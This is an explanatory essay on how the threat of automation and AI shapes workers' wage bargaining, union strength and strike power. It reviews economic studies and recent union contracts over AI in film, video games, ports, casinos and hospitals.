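In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) tested the idea on American workers' pay, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less because of the threat of automation, and an extra year of experience added less to their pay. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

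A household survey does not show whether a worker's employer has already automated, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of actual automation. Arnoud's original plan would have separated them better. Equitable Growth's grant description, *Automation threat and wage bargaining*, says that Arnoud intended to use British records linking employees to their firms and to look at firms that had not yet automated.

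*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) studies German manufacturing from 1998 to 2018 and reaches a different conclusion about unions. It measures the markdown, which is the ratio of what one more worker adds to a firm's revenue to what the firm pays that worker. The average factory had a markdown of 1.27, so its workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in.

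Byambasuren measured the threat by estimating each district's exposure to car-industry robots from how its employment was split among industries. Exposure might reflect local conditions, such as a boom that raises both robot purchases and wages, so Byambasuren used only the part of exposure that moved with the spread of robots in six other European countries, where local conditions in Germany should have had little influence.

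Across Germany as a whole, exposure to robots had no significant effect on the markdown or on wages. It had a clear effect on people doing routine tasks in East German districts with below-median union coverage, where one more robot per thousand workers raised the markdown by 0.05. For a routine worker at the national average, that increase would reduce their share of the extra euro from 77.5 cents to about 74.6. In districts with more union coverage, the estimate was about a tenth as large and not significantly different from zero.

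The threat would plausibly be most effective in eastern Germany, where workers have fewer other employers and are reluctant to move west. But this was one result among twelve combinations of region, union coverage and type of work. If the twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level almost half the time. The result held up when Byambasuren changed the set of comparison countries, but lost significance in some other checks, such as one that added robots from other industries.

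It is also uncertain whether the threat of automation caused the effect. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, which suggests that most workers faced only the possibility of being replaced. But routine workers in the low-union eastern districts also lost jobs as exposure to robots rose, so actual replacement may have weakened their bargaining position too. To separate the two explanations, Byambasuren controlled for the robots that firms actually bought, and the estimates hardly changed. But those data cover only 2014 to 2018, when exposure had no detectable effect on routine workers' markdown even without this control.

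Arnoud found the threat more damaging where unions were strong, and Byambasuren found it more damaging where they were weak. The formula allows for both results. When a union wins its members a larger share of the surplus, the threat can lower their pay by more, as with the translator who had 80%. But a union may also be able to delay a machine or make it more expensive to introduce, which lowers the employer's fallback. The first effect may be stronger in the United States and the second in Germany, where workers have a say in many workplace decisions through works councils. Nobody has tested this explanation. The two studies also measured different things: Arnoud looked at wages, and Byambasuren looked at the gap between wages and what workers produce, which can widen without a pay cut if workers produce more and get no raise.

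### When the wage cannot fall

In the formula, pay adjusts until the worker is worth keeping. In practice, wages are often less flexible because of union contracts, licensing rules or an employer's fear that a pay cut would ruin morale. Suppose the translator's wage is stuck at $70 and the software alone would earn the agency $50. The agency keeps $30 with the translator and $50 without, so it switches to the software. With a flexible wage, the agency and the translator would have settled on $45.

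The switch also wastes $10 an hour. The translator and the agency produced $100 an hour together, but now the agency earns $50 with the software and the translator earns $40 in a new job. The software was cheaper for the agency but no better at the job than the translator.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that between 1980 and 2016, US employers automated many jobs that paid more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, because they had the most to gain from automating those jobs. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Within each demographic group, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where these better-paid jobs would be expected.

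Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups since 1980. About a fifth of that comes from the loss of jobs that paid a premium, and the rest from lower demand for the groups' work. They also find that moving people out of these jobs offset 60–90% of the productivity gain from automation. These figures depend on assuming that the premium reflects luck or bargaining rather than skill, which is difficult to verify. If they are right, bargaining models that let wages adjust freely understate the eventual job losses from the threat of automation.

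A union that defends the wage but leaves the employer free to automate can lose the jobs. In *Automation and occupational wage trends*, published by the OECD, Parolin estimates that if US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in routine occupations might have kept pace with pay in low-paid occupations until 2015 instead of falling behind. But Parolin also finds that such gains may increasingly lead to job losses in routine occupations.

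Huetsch studied American local labour markets since 1980 and found that employment of workers exposed to automation fell faster where more of them were unionised. Younger workers lost more in both jobs and pay than older ones. Huetsch attributes this to firms with high costs of cutting staff, which start shrinking early, before they automate. The dockers and printers had accepted a similar division of the losses in their contracts, but here it could happen without anyone agreeing to it.

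### When AI raises the wage

The example so far assumes that the translator produces $100 an hour regardless of what the software can do, but translators can use the software too. If a translator using it produces $140 an hour, while the software alone would still earn $30, the surplus is $70 and the wage is $75, higher than before the software existed.

With the worker's fallback unchanged, the change in the wage is:

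change in *w* = *β* × (change in *y* − change in *e*)

AI raises pay if it adds more to what the worker and employer produce together than to what the employer could earn without the worker. Pay can therefore fall even when productivity rises a lot. If the software raised the translator's output to $140 but also let the employer earn $60 without the translator, the wage would be $60, which is $10 less than at the start.

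The outcome for many workers thus depends on how much of the job AI can do without them. Freund and Mann (2025) argue that automation changes the tasks within jobs long before it eliminates the jobs. If AI drafts a contract but a lawyer must still negotiate it and take responsibility for it, the draft is worth little to the firm without the lawyer, who can now handle more clients. Leduc and Liu got a similar result when their model included highly skilled workers who run the machines. Automation held down the pay of low-skilled workers and widened the pay gap between them and the highly skilled. The danger for the lawyer is that AI becomes able to do more of the job. The same technology can raise a worker's pay for years and then lower it once it can do the work alone.

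AI can also improve a worker's fallback. A translator who uses the software to run a one-person business might earn $60 there instead of $40. In the original bargain, with no threat of replacement, that would raise the wage from $70 to $80. But if clients can use the software just as easily, they may not need the translator's business either.

Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages, but their estimate does not cover cases where employers only threaten to automate. If the threat leads workers to accept lower pay, the unused machine adds nothing to output, so the fall in labour's share comes entirely from the pay cut.

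### Is technology to blame at all?

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, argue that political decisions weakened American workers, not machines. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they blame decisions that let unions decline, let the federal minimum wage lose value and gave low unemployment a lower priority. They point out that faster productivity growth, the usual measure of technical progress, has not historically gone with higher unemployment or more inequality. They accept that employers can use AI to speed up work and hold down pay, but argue that employers can do so only because they already have too much power, and that blaming technology distracts from this.

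Their remedies are better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and lower unemployment. In the formula, social insurance and lower unemployment raise the worker's fallback, and unions raise the worker's share of the surplus. All three would help whether or not AI was the original cause. But none directly limits the employer's fallback. Once the employer can earn $60 from the translator's job with AI alone, no surplus remains, so a larger share of it doesn't raise the wage.

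International comparisons give Bivens and Zipperer some support. In the eleven other industrial countries that Autor and Kausik examined, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, although employers there could buy much the same computers and robots as American employers could. Leduc and Liu themselves cite Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, who concluded that technology and globalisation contributed less to workers' loss of power than weaker unions and more powerful shareholders did.

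The argument from productivity is less convincing. The threat of automation could lower pay without any employer installing a machine. Productivity would then stay the same, so the absence of a link between productivity growth and inequality doesn't rule out an effect from the threat. Technology and policy may also work together. If Byambasuren's East German result is sound, robots there hurt workers only where unions were weak.

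### What evidence would separate these explanations

Employers who could automate a job but have not provide the best test of whether the threat of automation holds down pay. If it does, pay at these firms should fall behind pay for similar work that machines cannot do, while output per worker stays the same. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, output and pay should both rise at the firms that adopt it. If policy is the main reason pay lags, pay should lag wherever unions and minimum wages have weakened, by about as much in jobs that machines cannot do as in jobs they can.

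Testing this would take records that link workers to employers, show which employers use AI and for what, and cover the years before and after AI could do a given task. The studies above do not test this for current AI because they cover robots, computers and older software.

New AI models have known release dates, which makes the test easier. But a new model reaches nearly every employer at once, so researchers have few comparison firms that lack the option to automate. They could instead compare tasks within a firm, or compare workplaces where a union contract forbids replacing workers with AI to similar workplaces where it does not. They could also compare countries that have the same AI but different bargaining systems.

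Even then, steady wages would not prove that workers were safe from automation. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and colleagues on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons in the United States in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to replace them. Young people avoided the trade, and employers had to pay more to those who still entered it. The workforce in a threatened occupation can therefore shrink and age while pay for newcomers rises.

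## What happens to unions and strikes when fewer people are needed?

Workers can often win more together than alone, but a union needs members, its strikes must stop something the employer sells, and workers need a chance to organise before the employer can discourage them. AI could make all three harder. The most systematic evidence is on membership, but it concerns industrial robots, not AI.

### Do robots shrink unions?

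Union density, the percentage of employees who are union members, fell in western Europe by about 3.8 percentage points a decade between 2002 and 2018. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much robots contributed. Few countries publish density for regions or industries, so the researchers built their own figures for 15 countries. They used a large survey to estimate how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union. One type, for example, might be a female doctor in her thirties with a master's degree, working in the Paris region. They then weighted these estimates by the number of workers of each type in the census.

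Agnolin and colleagues counted a region as exposed to robots if it had long specialised in industries that later installed many of them. Strong unions may lead employers to automate, which would distort a simple comparison of regions. The researchers therefore used only the part of exposure that they could predict from worldwide advances in computing and from how replaceable each industry's workers were in 1980.

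A typical difference in exposure, estimated at 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered a region's union density by about 0.18 percentage points. The average region lost about twice that much every year. The effect sounds larger when reported as 34.4% of a standard deviation, because little variation remains after removing national trends and fixed differences between regions.

Robots lowered union density by moving jobs to less unionised industries. Suppose 40% of 100,000 factory workers are union members, and 20,000 of the jobs disappear while warehouses hire 20,000 people, of whom 10% are members. Overall density drops from 40% to 34%, even though it is still 40% in the remaining factories. In the European data, the industries with the highest density in 2002 later received the most robots, and industries that received more robots shrank as a share of employment. Density also fell within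 industries, but Agnolin and colleagues found no clear sign that robots caused that part of the decline. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a summary by the same researchers, explains that the growing service industries are harder to organise because firms are small, staff leave often and jobs are insecure.

The method can detect the effect of a changing mix of workers more easily than the effect of workers turning away from unions. In the main version, each type of worker's chance of being a member follows only a national trend, so a region's membership rate can diverge from the rest of its country only if its mix of workers changes. If robots led factory workers in one industry to give up on their union, the estimates would largely exclude this effect. Agnolin and colleagues found similar results when they gave each sector its own trend, which partly answers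 this objection.

Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022) reached the opposite conclusion for the same years in *Blame the Robots?*, a University of Antwerp working paper. In surveys from 18 European countries and the United States, they found no significant link between the number of robots in a country and a worker's chance of being a union member. They also calculated that in most countries membership would have fallen even further by 2018 if the workforce had kept its 2002 mix of occupations, industries, ages and education. Teachers and health workers are among the most unionised employees, and their share of jobs had grown. Compared with similar people in manufacturing, workers in education and research were about 12 percentage points more likely to be members, while those in private services were about 8 points less likely.

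Both results could be right. The Antwerp calculation covers every change in the mix of jobs, and the growth of teaching and nursing had little to do with robots. Robots could have moved factory jobs into warehouses while governments were hiring teachers. The Antwerp models that control for sector also compare workers within the same sector, so they would miss members lost when jobs shift between sectors.

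The Antwerp estimate is imprecise too, because it relies on country-level robot data from only 19 countries. It is consistent with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points in membership to a rise of 1 for each additional robot per thousand workers, a range that easily includes an effect of the size Agnolin and colleagues found. Together, the two studies suggest that robots weakened unions somewhat but were not the main reason for their decline.

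AI may affect union density differently because it threatens different jobs. In the United States, about a third of public employees are union members, but only about 6% of private-sector employees are. If AI eliminated non-union office jobs, density would rise even if unions gained no members. If AI displaced workers across the economy, density would be almost meaningless, since a union could represent every employee of a large company and still have only twelve members there.

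Unions that offer more than wage bargaining may keep members who lose their jobs. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, unions help run unemployment insurance. Haapanala and colleagues found that the three Nordic countries had the highest membership in 2002 and the smallest relative declines afterwards, while Belgium's membership grew. Unemployed members cannot strike, but their union can still speak for them.

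### Whom do strong unions protect?

*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022), a companion study of 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019, examines whether strong unions soften the effect of robots on jobs. It follows groups of workers defined by age, sex and education. Where unions were strong and robots spread quickly, industrial employment fell among young and less-educated workers, stayed roughly the same among older workers and rose among graduates. The dockers' and printers' contracts had divided the losses in much the same way.

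Less-educated workers started from a better position in strongly unionised countries, though. When robots were spreading slowly, about 21% of them worked in industry there, compared with 16% in weakly unionised countries. When robots were spreading fast, the share was 18–19% in both groups of countries. Among workers under 35, the share in industrial jobs when robots were spreading fast was almost twice as high in weakly unionised countries as in strongly unionised ones.

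Most young people whom industry did not hire found something else to do. Unemployment among less-educated workers stayed low in strongly unionised countries, however fast robots spread. It fell with robot growth in weakly unionised countries, but only to about the level strongly unionised countries already had. *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment* (Lewandowski and Szymczak, 2024) also reports that robots increased the share of workers in atypical jobs in 13 EU countries, but less so where more workers were union members.

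These results compare countries that also differ in schooling, welfare and much else. Countries that added robots also tended to gain industrial jobs, probably because expanding factories buy more machines, so the results cannot show how robots affect workers when demand is weak. Membership is also a poor measure of union strength in a country like France, where about one worker in ten is a member but collective agreements cover nearly everyone. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026), which draws on data for 24.5 million workers in 15 countries, therefore uses both membership and coverage.

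### What does a strike cost the employer?

A strike costs an employer the income from the lost output, minus the wages it saves. Suppose an insurer's claims office employs 200 people at $200 a day each and earns $100,000 a day before wages. If all 200 stop work and nothing gets done, the insurer loses $100,000 but saves $40,000 in wages, a net loss of $60,000 a day. If AI can keep part of the office running, the loss is smaller.

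| Output AI keeps running | Earnings lost per day | Wages saved per day | Insurer's net loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 30% | $70,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 | gains $20,000 |

Suppose the staff want a 5% raise, which would cost the insurer $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over a year of 250 working days. Without AI, a strike costs the insurer that much in just over eight days. The staff lose about $333,000 in wages over those days and, if they win, earn it back in eight months. If AI keeps half of the office running, the strike has to last 50 days to cost the insurer $500,000. The staff then lose $2 million in wages and need four years of the higher pay to recover it. In this example, AI that does half the work cuts the insurer's daily loss to a sixth, because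 the insurer still saves every striker's wages.

Strikes could lose much of their force before AI is good enough to replace the staff, and so before anyone loses a job. At an insurer, for example, AI might settle simple claims for a month while the difficult ones pile up. No insurer would accept that permanently, but many could tolerate it during a strike.

Automation has already made strikes less disruptive in some industries. About 675,000 American telephone workers struck for three weeks in August 1983. Automatic switches kept connecting the calls that customers dialled themselves, and managers stood in for operators, so most people could still use the telephone. However, repairs and new installations were delayed, and such backlogs grow as a strike continues. Workers who can hold out long enough may still win, but they need a strike fund, and a union with fewer members collects less money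 for one.

Balcázar (2022) argues in *Unions and robots* that workers have less reason to join a union once machines make its strikes cost the employer little. Using data on US congressional districts from 2004 to 2014, Balcázar estimates that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a district's union membership by about 700 people, but finds no effect on strikes. It is hard to tell from this whether strikes became less effective, because American strikes were rare in those years and a weaker strike threat would affect what unions settled for as well as how often they walked out.

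### How a few workers can stop everything

A claims office can run at half speed during a strike because each claim is separate. But many businesses depend on a chain of tasks. If people still do one of those tasks, they can stop the whole business by striking, even if the rest is automated.

At the port of Rotterdam, for example, APM opened a fully automated terminal in 2015 (Fortune, 2015), but people still do the lashing, which means securing containers on a ship and releasing them when it arrives. On 8 October 2025, about 700 workers at two lashing companies went on strike for higher pay. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remains at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025) reported that most container handling had stopped and that the strike affected all four main terminal operators, including APM.

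Rotterdam's lashers normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day (Maritime Professional, *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port*, 2025), or about 24 for each striker. The terminals could still load barges, trains and trucks, which need no lashing (Axxess International, *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe*, 2025). The union paused the strike after a week (International Transport Workers' Federation [ITF], 2025).

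Economists have a set of rules for when a group like this can raise its pay without losing many jobs. Alfred Marshall set them out in 1890, using plasterers as an example, and John Hicks refined them in 1932. A group is in a strong position when:

- the employer cannot easily replace it with machines or other workers
- customers will keep buying if the price goes up
- its wages are a small part of total costs
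- the suppliers of the other things the employer needs cannot easily take them elsewhere, so they have to accept less when the group gets more

The lashers met most of these conditions. No machine was ready to do their job, and lashing is a small part of the cost of shipping a container. A container terminal can't be moved. Shipping lines could in principle use another port, but Antwerp, the obvious alternative, also had industrial action that week (Bloomberg, *Strikes Worsen Shipping Congestion at Europe’s Two Biggest Ports*, 2025).

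A formula combines the first three rules. If the prices of other inputs stay the same, the percentage of a group's jobs that disappear when its wage rises by 1% is:

*j* = *s* × *D* + (1 − *s*) × *R*

Here *s* is the group's share of total costs, *D* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and *R* measures how easily the employer can replace the group. If a group accounts for 2% of costs, with *D* = 1 and *R* = 0.1, a 10% raise eliminates about 1.2% of its jobs. If the group accounted for half of costs, the same raise would eliminate 5.5%.

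If a machine that can do the job raises *R* to 3, the small group loses about 30% of its jobs after a 10% raise, and the large one about 20%. Hicks added that being a small part of costs helps workers only while *D* is larger than *R*, meaning that customers can switch to other products more easily than the employer can replace the workers.

Bargaining power that depends on one remaining task may not last, and few workers have it. The lashers could stop the port to seek their own raise, but this didn't help dockers who had already lost their jobs. In the United States, federal law also bans most strikes in support of another employer's workers.

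A strike also shows the employer how much it would gain by automating the last task still done by people. *The robots strike back?* (2026), a study of 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017, found no conclusive evidence that strikes lead to more robots overall. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries where the state and collective agreements regulate employment lightly, and with slower automation in more regulated and cooperative ones. Burdin found that European workplaces with employee representatives used more robots, especially where wage bargaining was centralised. This may be because representatives help arrange the training and new working hours that robots require. Neither finding establishes causation, but both count against the idea that employers automate mainly to defeat unions.

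### Monitoring workers and their unions

Before a union can call a strike, workers have to find out who else is unhappy and persuade them to act. US law forbids employers to spy on these efforts. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America told a congressional subcommittee that AI makes such spying much cheaper. Companies have long been able to record emails, keystrokes, locations and video, but they lacked the staff to review it all. Software can now review the recordings and send managers a summary.

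The best-known cases involve Amazon. Steffens cites a study of the company's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, which found that Amazon had monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private, and sorted posts that mentioned complaints or planned strikes. Amazon also built a mapping system that combined data on supposed threats to the business, including local union branches and organising at its Whole Foods shops. Journalists reported on that system in October 2020, so it predates today's AI. These cases show that a large employer wanted such information, but not how much it affected whether workers organised.

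Steffens was arguing for new regulation, and some figures in the testimony should be read with caution. The claim that nearly three-quarters of US employers use tracking tools comes from a survey by ExpressVPN, a company that sells privacy software. It is easier to confirm that the legal penalties are weak. An employer caught spying on organisers may only have to post a notice admitting it.

Employers also have ordinary reasons for monitoring, such as preventing accidents and theft or recording working hours correctly. A school bus driver quoted by Steffens says the cameras on the buses were originally there to protect children. Managers later used the footage in disciplinary cases, and the driver believes they also used the cameras to read drivers' text messages. An employer can therefore use a system installed for safety to watch organisers, without buying anything new.

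Monitoring can also lower pay where no union exists. In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued that employers who cannot see how hard people work pay them extra, so that they have something to lose if a manager catches them slacking. In a simplified version, slacking is worth *g* dollars a day to the worker, and the chance of getting caught and dismissed is *p*. The worker has no reason to slack if the wage is at least:

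*w* = *f* + *g*/*p*

where *f* is the worker's fallback, as in the earlier wage formula. If slacking is worth $10 a day and managers catch one slacker in four, the employer has to pay $40 a day above the fallback. If software catches everyone, $10 is enough. In the full theory, employers respond to the lower wage by hiring more people, so some of the unemployed gain from what existing workers lose.

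### Pay set by algorithm

Unions have traditionally demanded the same rate for the same job. A common rate protects individuals from favouritism and gives everyone the same reason to support a pay claim. Software that sets pay separately for each worker or task undermines it. The law professor Veena Dubal, who studied ride-hail drivers in California, calls the practice "algorithmic wage discrimination". Those drivers could earn different amounts for much the same work, under formulas that changed often and that they could not see. Steffens reports that the practice has spread to apps through which hospitals hire nurses for single shifts.

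Suppose a company needs three drivers, and the lowest fares they would accept for a trip are $10, $14 and $18. If it has to offer everyone the same fare, it must pay $18 each, or $54 in total. If it can predict the lowest fare each driver will accept, it can offer only that and pay $42 in total. The driver who needed the money most gets $8 less, and each driver sees only their own offer, so none of them can easily tell that the company is paying them different fares.

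Ride-hail companies say pay varies with the time, place and demand for a trip. Higher fares at busy times bring out more drivers, which helps passengers and the drivers who turn up. But a driver who gets a low offer cannot tell whether demand was low or the software predicted that they would accept it. Only the company can compare all the offers, unless drivers pool their records or a court or regulator makes the company disclose them.

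### Information at the bargaining table

Hicks also pointed out that most strikes are wasteful for both sides, since the employer and the union could have agreed on the same terms without one. In this view, strikes happen largely because one side misjudges how long the other will hold out. An employer that could estimate how long its workers would hold out from staff messages, attendance and overtime records could offer just enough to prevent a strike. Both sides would avoid the strike, but the union would lose any gains it used to make from the employer's uncertainty. So far this is a fear, since the documented cases of monitoring concern organising, not pay talks.

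Unions already know too little about what a company's AI can do. They can use AI to study the company's published accounts or compare contracts, but they can't see its internal tests. If an insurer says its software could handle 60% of claims without staff, the union has to decide whether to believe it. The union may give up a raise it could have won if it believes a false claim, or call a strike that costs the insurer little if it dismisses a true one. It can check only if the insurer discloses how the software performs, and some unions have begun to demand such disclosure in their contracts.

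## What have unions won over AI so far?

Since 2023, American unions have negotiated over AI in film and television, video games, ports, casinos, hospitals and newsrooms. Most of the terms they have won either control how an employer uses AI or require the employer to talk to the union first. Few prevent job cuts. Dockworkers and performers, who could already stop production, won the strictest terms. Most of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens have no union.

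### Writers: credit and pay

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts. Vice reported that the studios refused and instead offered an annual meeting about new technology. The writers went on strike for 148 days.

The settlement lets studios use AI but removes one way of saving money with it. Writers earn less for rewriting a screenplay than for writing one, so a studio could have generated a rough script with AI and hired a writer only to fix it. Under the contract, that writer now gets the pay and credit of a first author. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, studios must also tell writers when material they give them contains AI-generated text, and they cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it if the studio agrees.

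These rules apply once a studio has hired a writer, but they do not require it to hire one. Staffing rules elsewhere in the contract do more to protect jobs. On many series, studios must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who is in charge. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more series on pay television and streaming.

The WGA's 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI, and in 2026 the union asked that writers be paid when studios do so. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes John August, a union negotiator, who accepted that the studios own the scripts but argued that writers have always received a share when studios make money from their work again.

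The union got much less than that. Under the contract text published by the WGA, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The duty covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies, so a studio could train its own model on its scripts without giving this notice.

The writers had little leverage in 2026. Before the talks, Davies reported in the Los Angeles Times that few observers expected another strike because many members were struggling to find work. The union also needed money for its health fund, and it won $280 million in new employer contributions over four years, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. In April, 90% of those voting approved the contract.

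### Actors: consent

Actors have a claim that most workers lack, because an AI copy of an actor uses that person's own face or voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck against the film and television studios from July to November 2023 and won performers a right of consent over digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of them. SAG-AFTRA told its members that producers also need consent if they prompt an AI system with an actor's name and features and the resulting character has a recognisable eye, ear, nose or mouth.

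The union's 2026 contract closes several gaps in those terms. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), for films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. Producers must also pay at least the rate for a day's acting to use a replica they did not create, such as one the actor already owns.

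Producers also cannot use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused the work. Video-game performers had won a similar right in the 2025 agreement that ended their strike. They can suspend their consent to new AI material while on strike, according to PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*. Their strike lasted 320 days, according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*.

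These terms protect the strike, because without them a studio could keep producing with copies of the strikers. But a studio could still try to use AI characters that don't resemble any real person.

The film contract calls AI-generated characters "synthetics", and the best known is an actress named Tilly Norwood. The union was expected to demand a "Tilly tax", under which a production using a synthetic would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was out of the question because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. Employers' concern is reasonable, since a rule written before anyone has used a technology may block uses that nobody would object to. But if the union waits until studios rely on synthetics, the studios will have less to lose from a strike over them.

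In the compromise, producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The contract does not define that phrase. Producers must notify the union and bargain with it. If they break these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed the actor's lost pay.

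Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will itself deter producers, and expects each case to take about a month. A month's delay is expensive for a production that has booked stages and a crew. It would matter much less to a production made almost entirely with AI, which would also employ the fewest actors.

More than 90% of the actors' union members who voted in June approved the contract, but only about 19% of members voted, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). There had been no serious prospect of a strike.

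### Who gets paid when AI raises output?

SAG-AFTRA's video-game agreement comes closest to giving workers a share of what AI produces. A performer whose replica voices new dialogue earns a fee for each line of about ten words, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

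A fee per line works because everyone can tell whose voice it is, but most workers' contributions are harder to trace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems each agent solved per hour by 15% and helped beginners most. The assistant had learned from the agents' own conversations, but no agent could point to a sentence and claim a fee for it. Without a union, the company alone decides whether to use such a gain to raise pay, shorten hours or cut staff.

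### Dockworkers: limits on machines

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. Its members struck from 1 to 3 October 2024 (Progressive Railroading, *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX*, 2025). The strike ended because the two sides agreed on wages, but they left automation for later talks.

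The final contract raises top pay by 62% over six years, to $63 an hour, and bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. The previous contract already had such a ban, IHS Markit reported. Supply Chain Dive notes that "fully automated" means working without any human interaction, so the ban still allows a crane that needs a person for part of each lift. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment if they give job guarantees, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

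The contract is much stricter about office work. In USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the employers' alliance, employers promise not to use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical tasks. Dockside clerks record containers as they arrive, plan where each one goes on the ship and track working hours. They must also check every truck's details at the gate by eye, in real time. The ban is a work-preservation clause, which reserves certain work for the employees a union represents. It resembles the work rules that West Coast dockers sold in 1960. But it leaves some room for argument, because the same clause refers new terminal software and optical readers to a joint committee instead of ruling them out.

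The union also won ways to check whether employers are complying. Selected clerks can see who has changed what in a terminal's computer system, and the union can ask for an audit by a firm both sides choose. An operator that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockers may stop work, which the contract otherwise forbids.

The right to stop work is the more serious penalty, because a strike could cost the operator its entire income. At the top rate of $54 an hour from October 2026, a clerk earns $432 for an eight-hour day, so the daily fine equals the wages of about 23 clerks. A large terminal that replaced more clerks than that would save money even after paying the fine.

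Employers say automation makes ports safer and more efficient. *Strike Averted*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that when the two sides announced their deal, they said semi-automated cranes would also create jobs. The union has claimed that automation eliminated about 600 dock jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Both claims could be true if the new jobs were in other places or went to other people. Either way, shippers and their customers pay for work that a machine could do more cheaply. Dockworkers can impose that cost because so much trade has to pass through the ports.

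### Notice, severance and the Bronx nurses

Workers who cannot shut down a port, as dockworkers can, have mostly settled for advance notice, talks and compensation. The Culinary Union, which represents casino and hotel staff in Las Vegas, reached agreements with the largest casino companies in November 2023, days before a planned strike. Under the agreements, workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service, and the employer must bargain in good faith before it introduces AI.

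Severance helps the worker who leaves but does little to protect the job. A bartender with ten years' service would get $20,000. If employing that bartender costs $60,000 a year, an employer who switches to a machine that does the job for almost nothing would recover the severance in about four months.

In technology, the Communications Workers of America asked for privacy protections and for training before employers introduce AI. It won part of this in 2025 agreements with Microsoft, which cover some of the company's video-game staff. Most American software engineers have no union contract.

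A right to talks over AI may guarantee little, as nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, found in 2026. In January they joined a strike of New York City nurses and stayed out for 41 days. The contract they won obliges the hospital to meet with the union if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing, and to try to avoid the reduction. In July, twelve nurses who coordinated patients' care after discharge learned that the hospital had given their work to an outside company, Datavant, which their union says relies heavily on AI. The union has filed a grievance because the hospital did not meet with it first, according to Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*.

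Montefiore replies that it does not know exactly what technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. If an arbitrator accepts this argument, any employer could avoid such a clause by buying the work from a contractor and not asking how it is done. The nurses could lose even if the arbitrator rejects it, because the clause requires a meeting and an effort to avoid staff cuts but does not specify what happens if the effort fails.

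The dockers also guarded against outsourcing in their contract. A shipping company that sells the trailers used to move containers must make the buyer promise to keep using the union's mechanics until September 2030. The buyer must impose the same condition on anyone it sells the trailers to.

Journalists have asked for similar protection. The NewsGuild, their main American union, began campaigning in late 2025 to ban layoffs and pay cuts due to AI. Its first demand is that no AI should write and publish original work without human oversight, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). The union's members at the New York Times rallied for stronger AI terms in May 2026.

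### What must American employers bargain over?

The National Labor Relations Act requires US employers to bargain in good faith with their workers' union over pay and working conditions. An employer that lays people off because of AI almost certainly has to bargain over the effects, such as severance. But by then it has already decided on the layoffs, and the union has little left to bargain with. It is unclear whether the employer must also bargain over the decision to lay people off.

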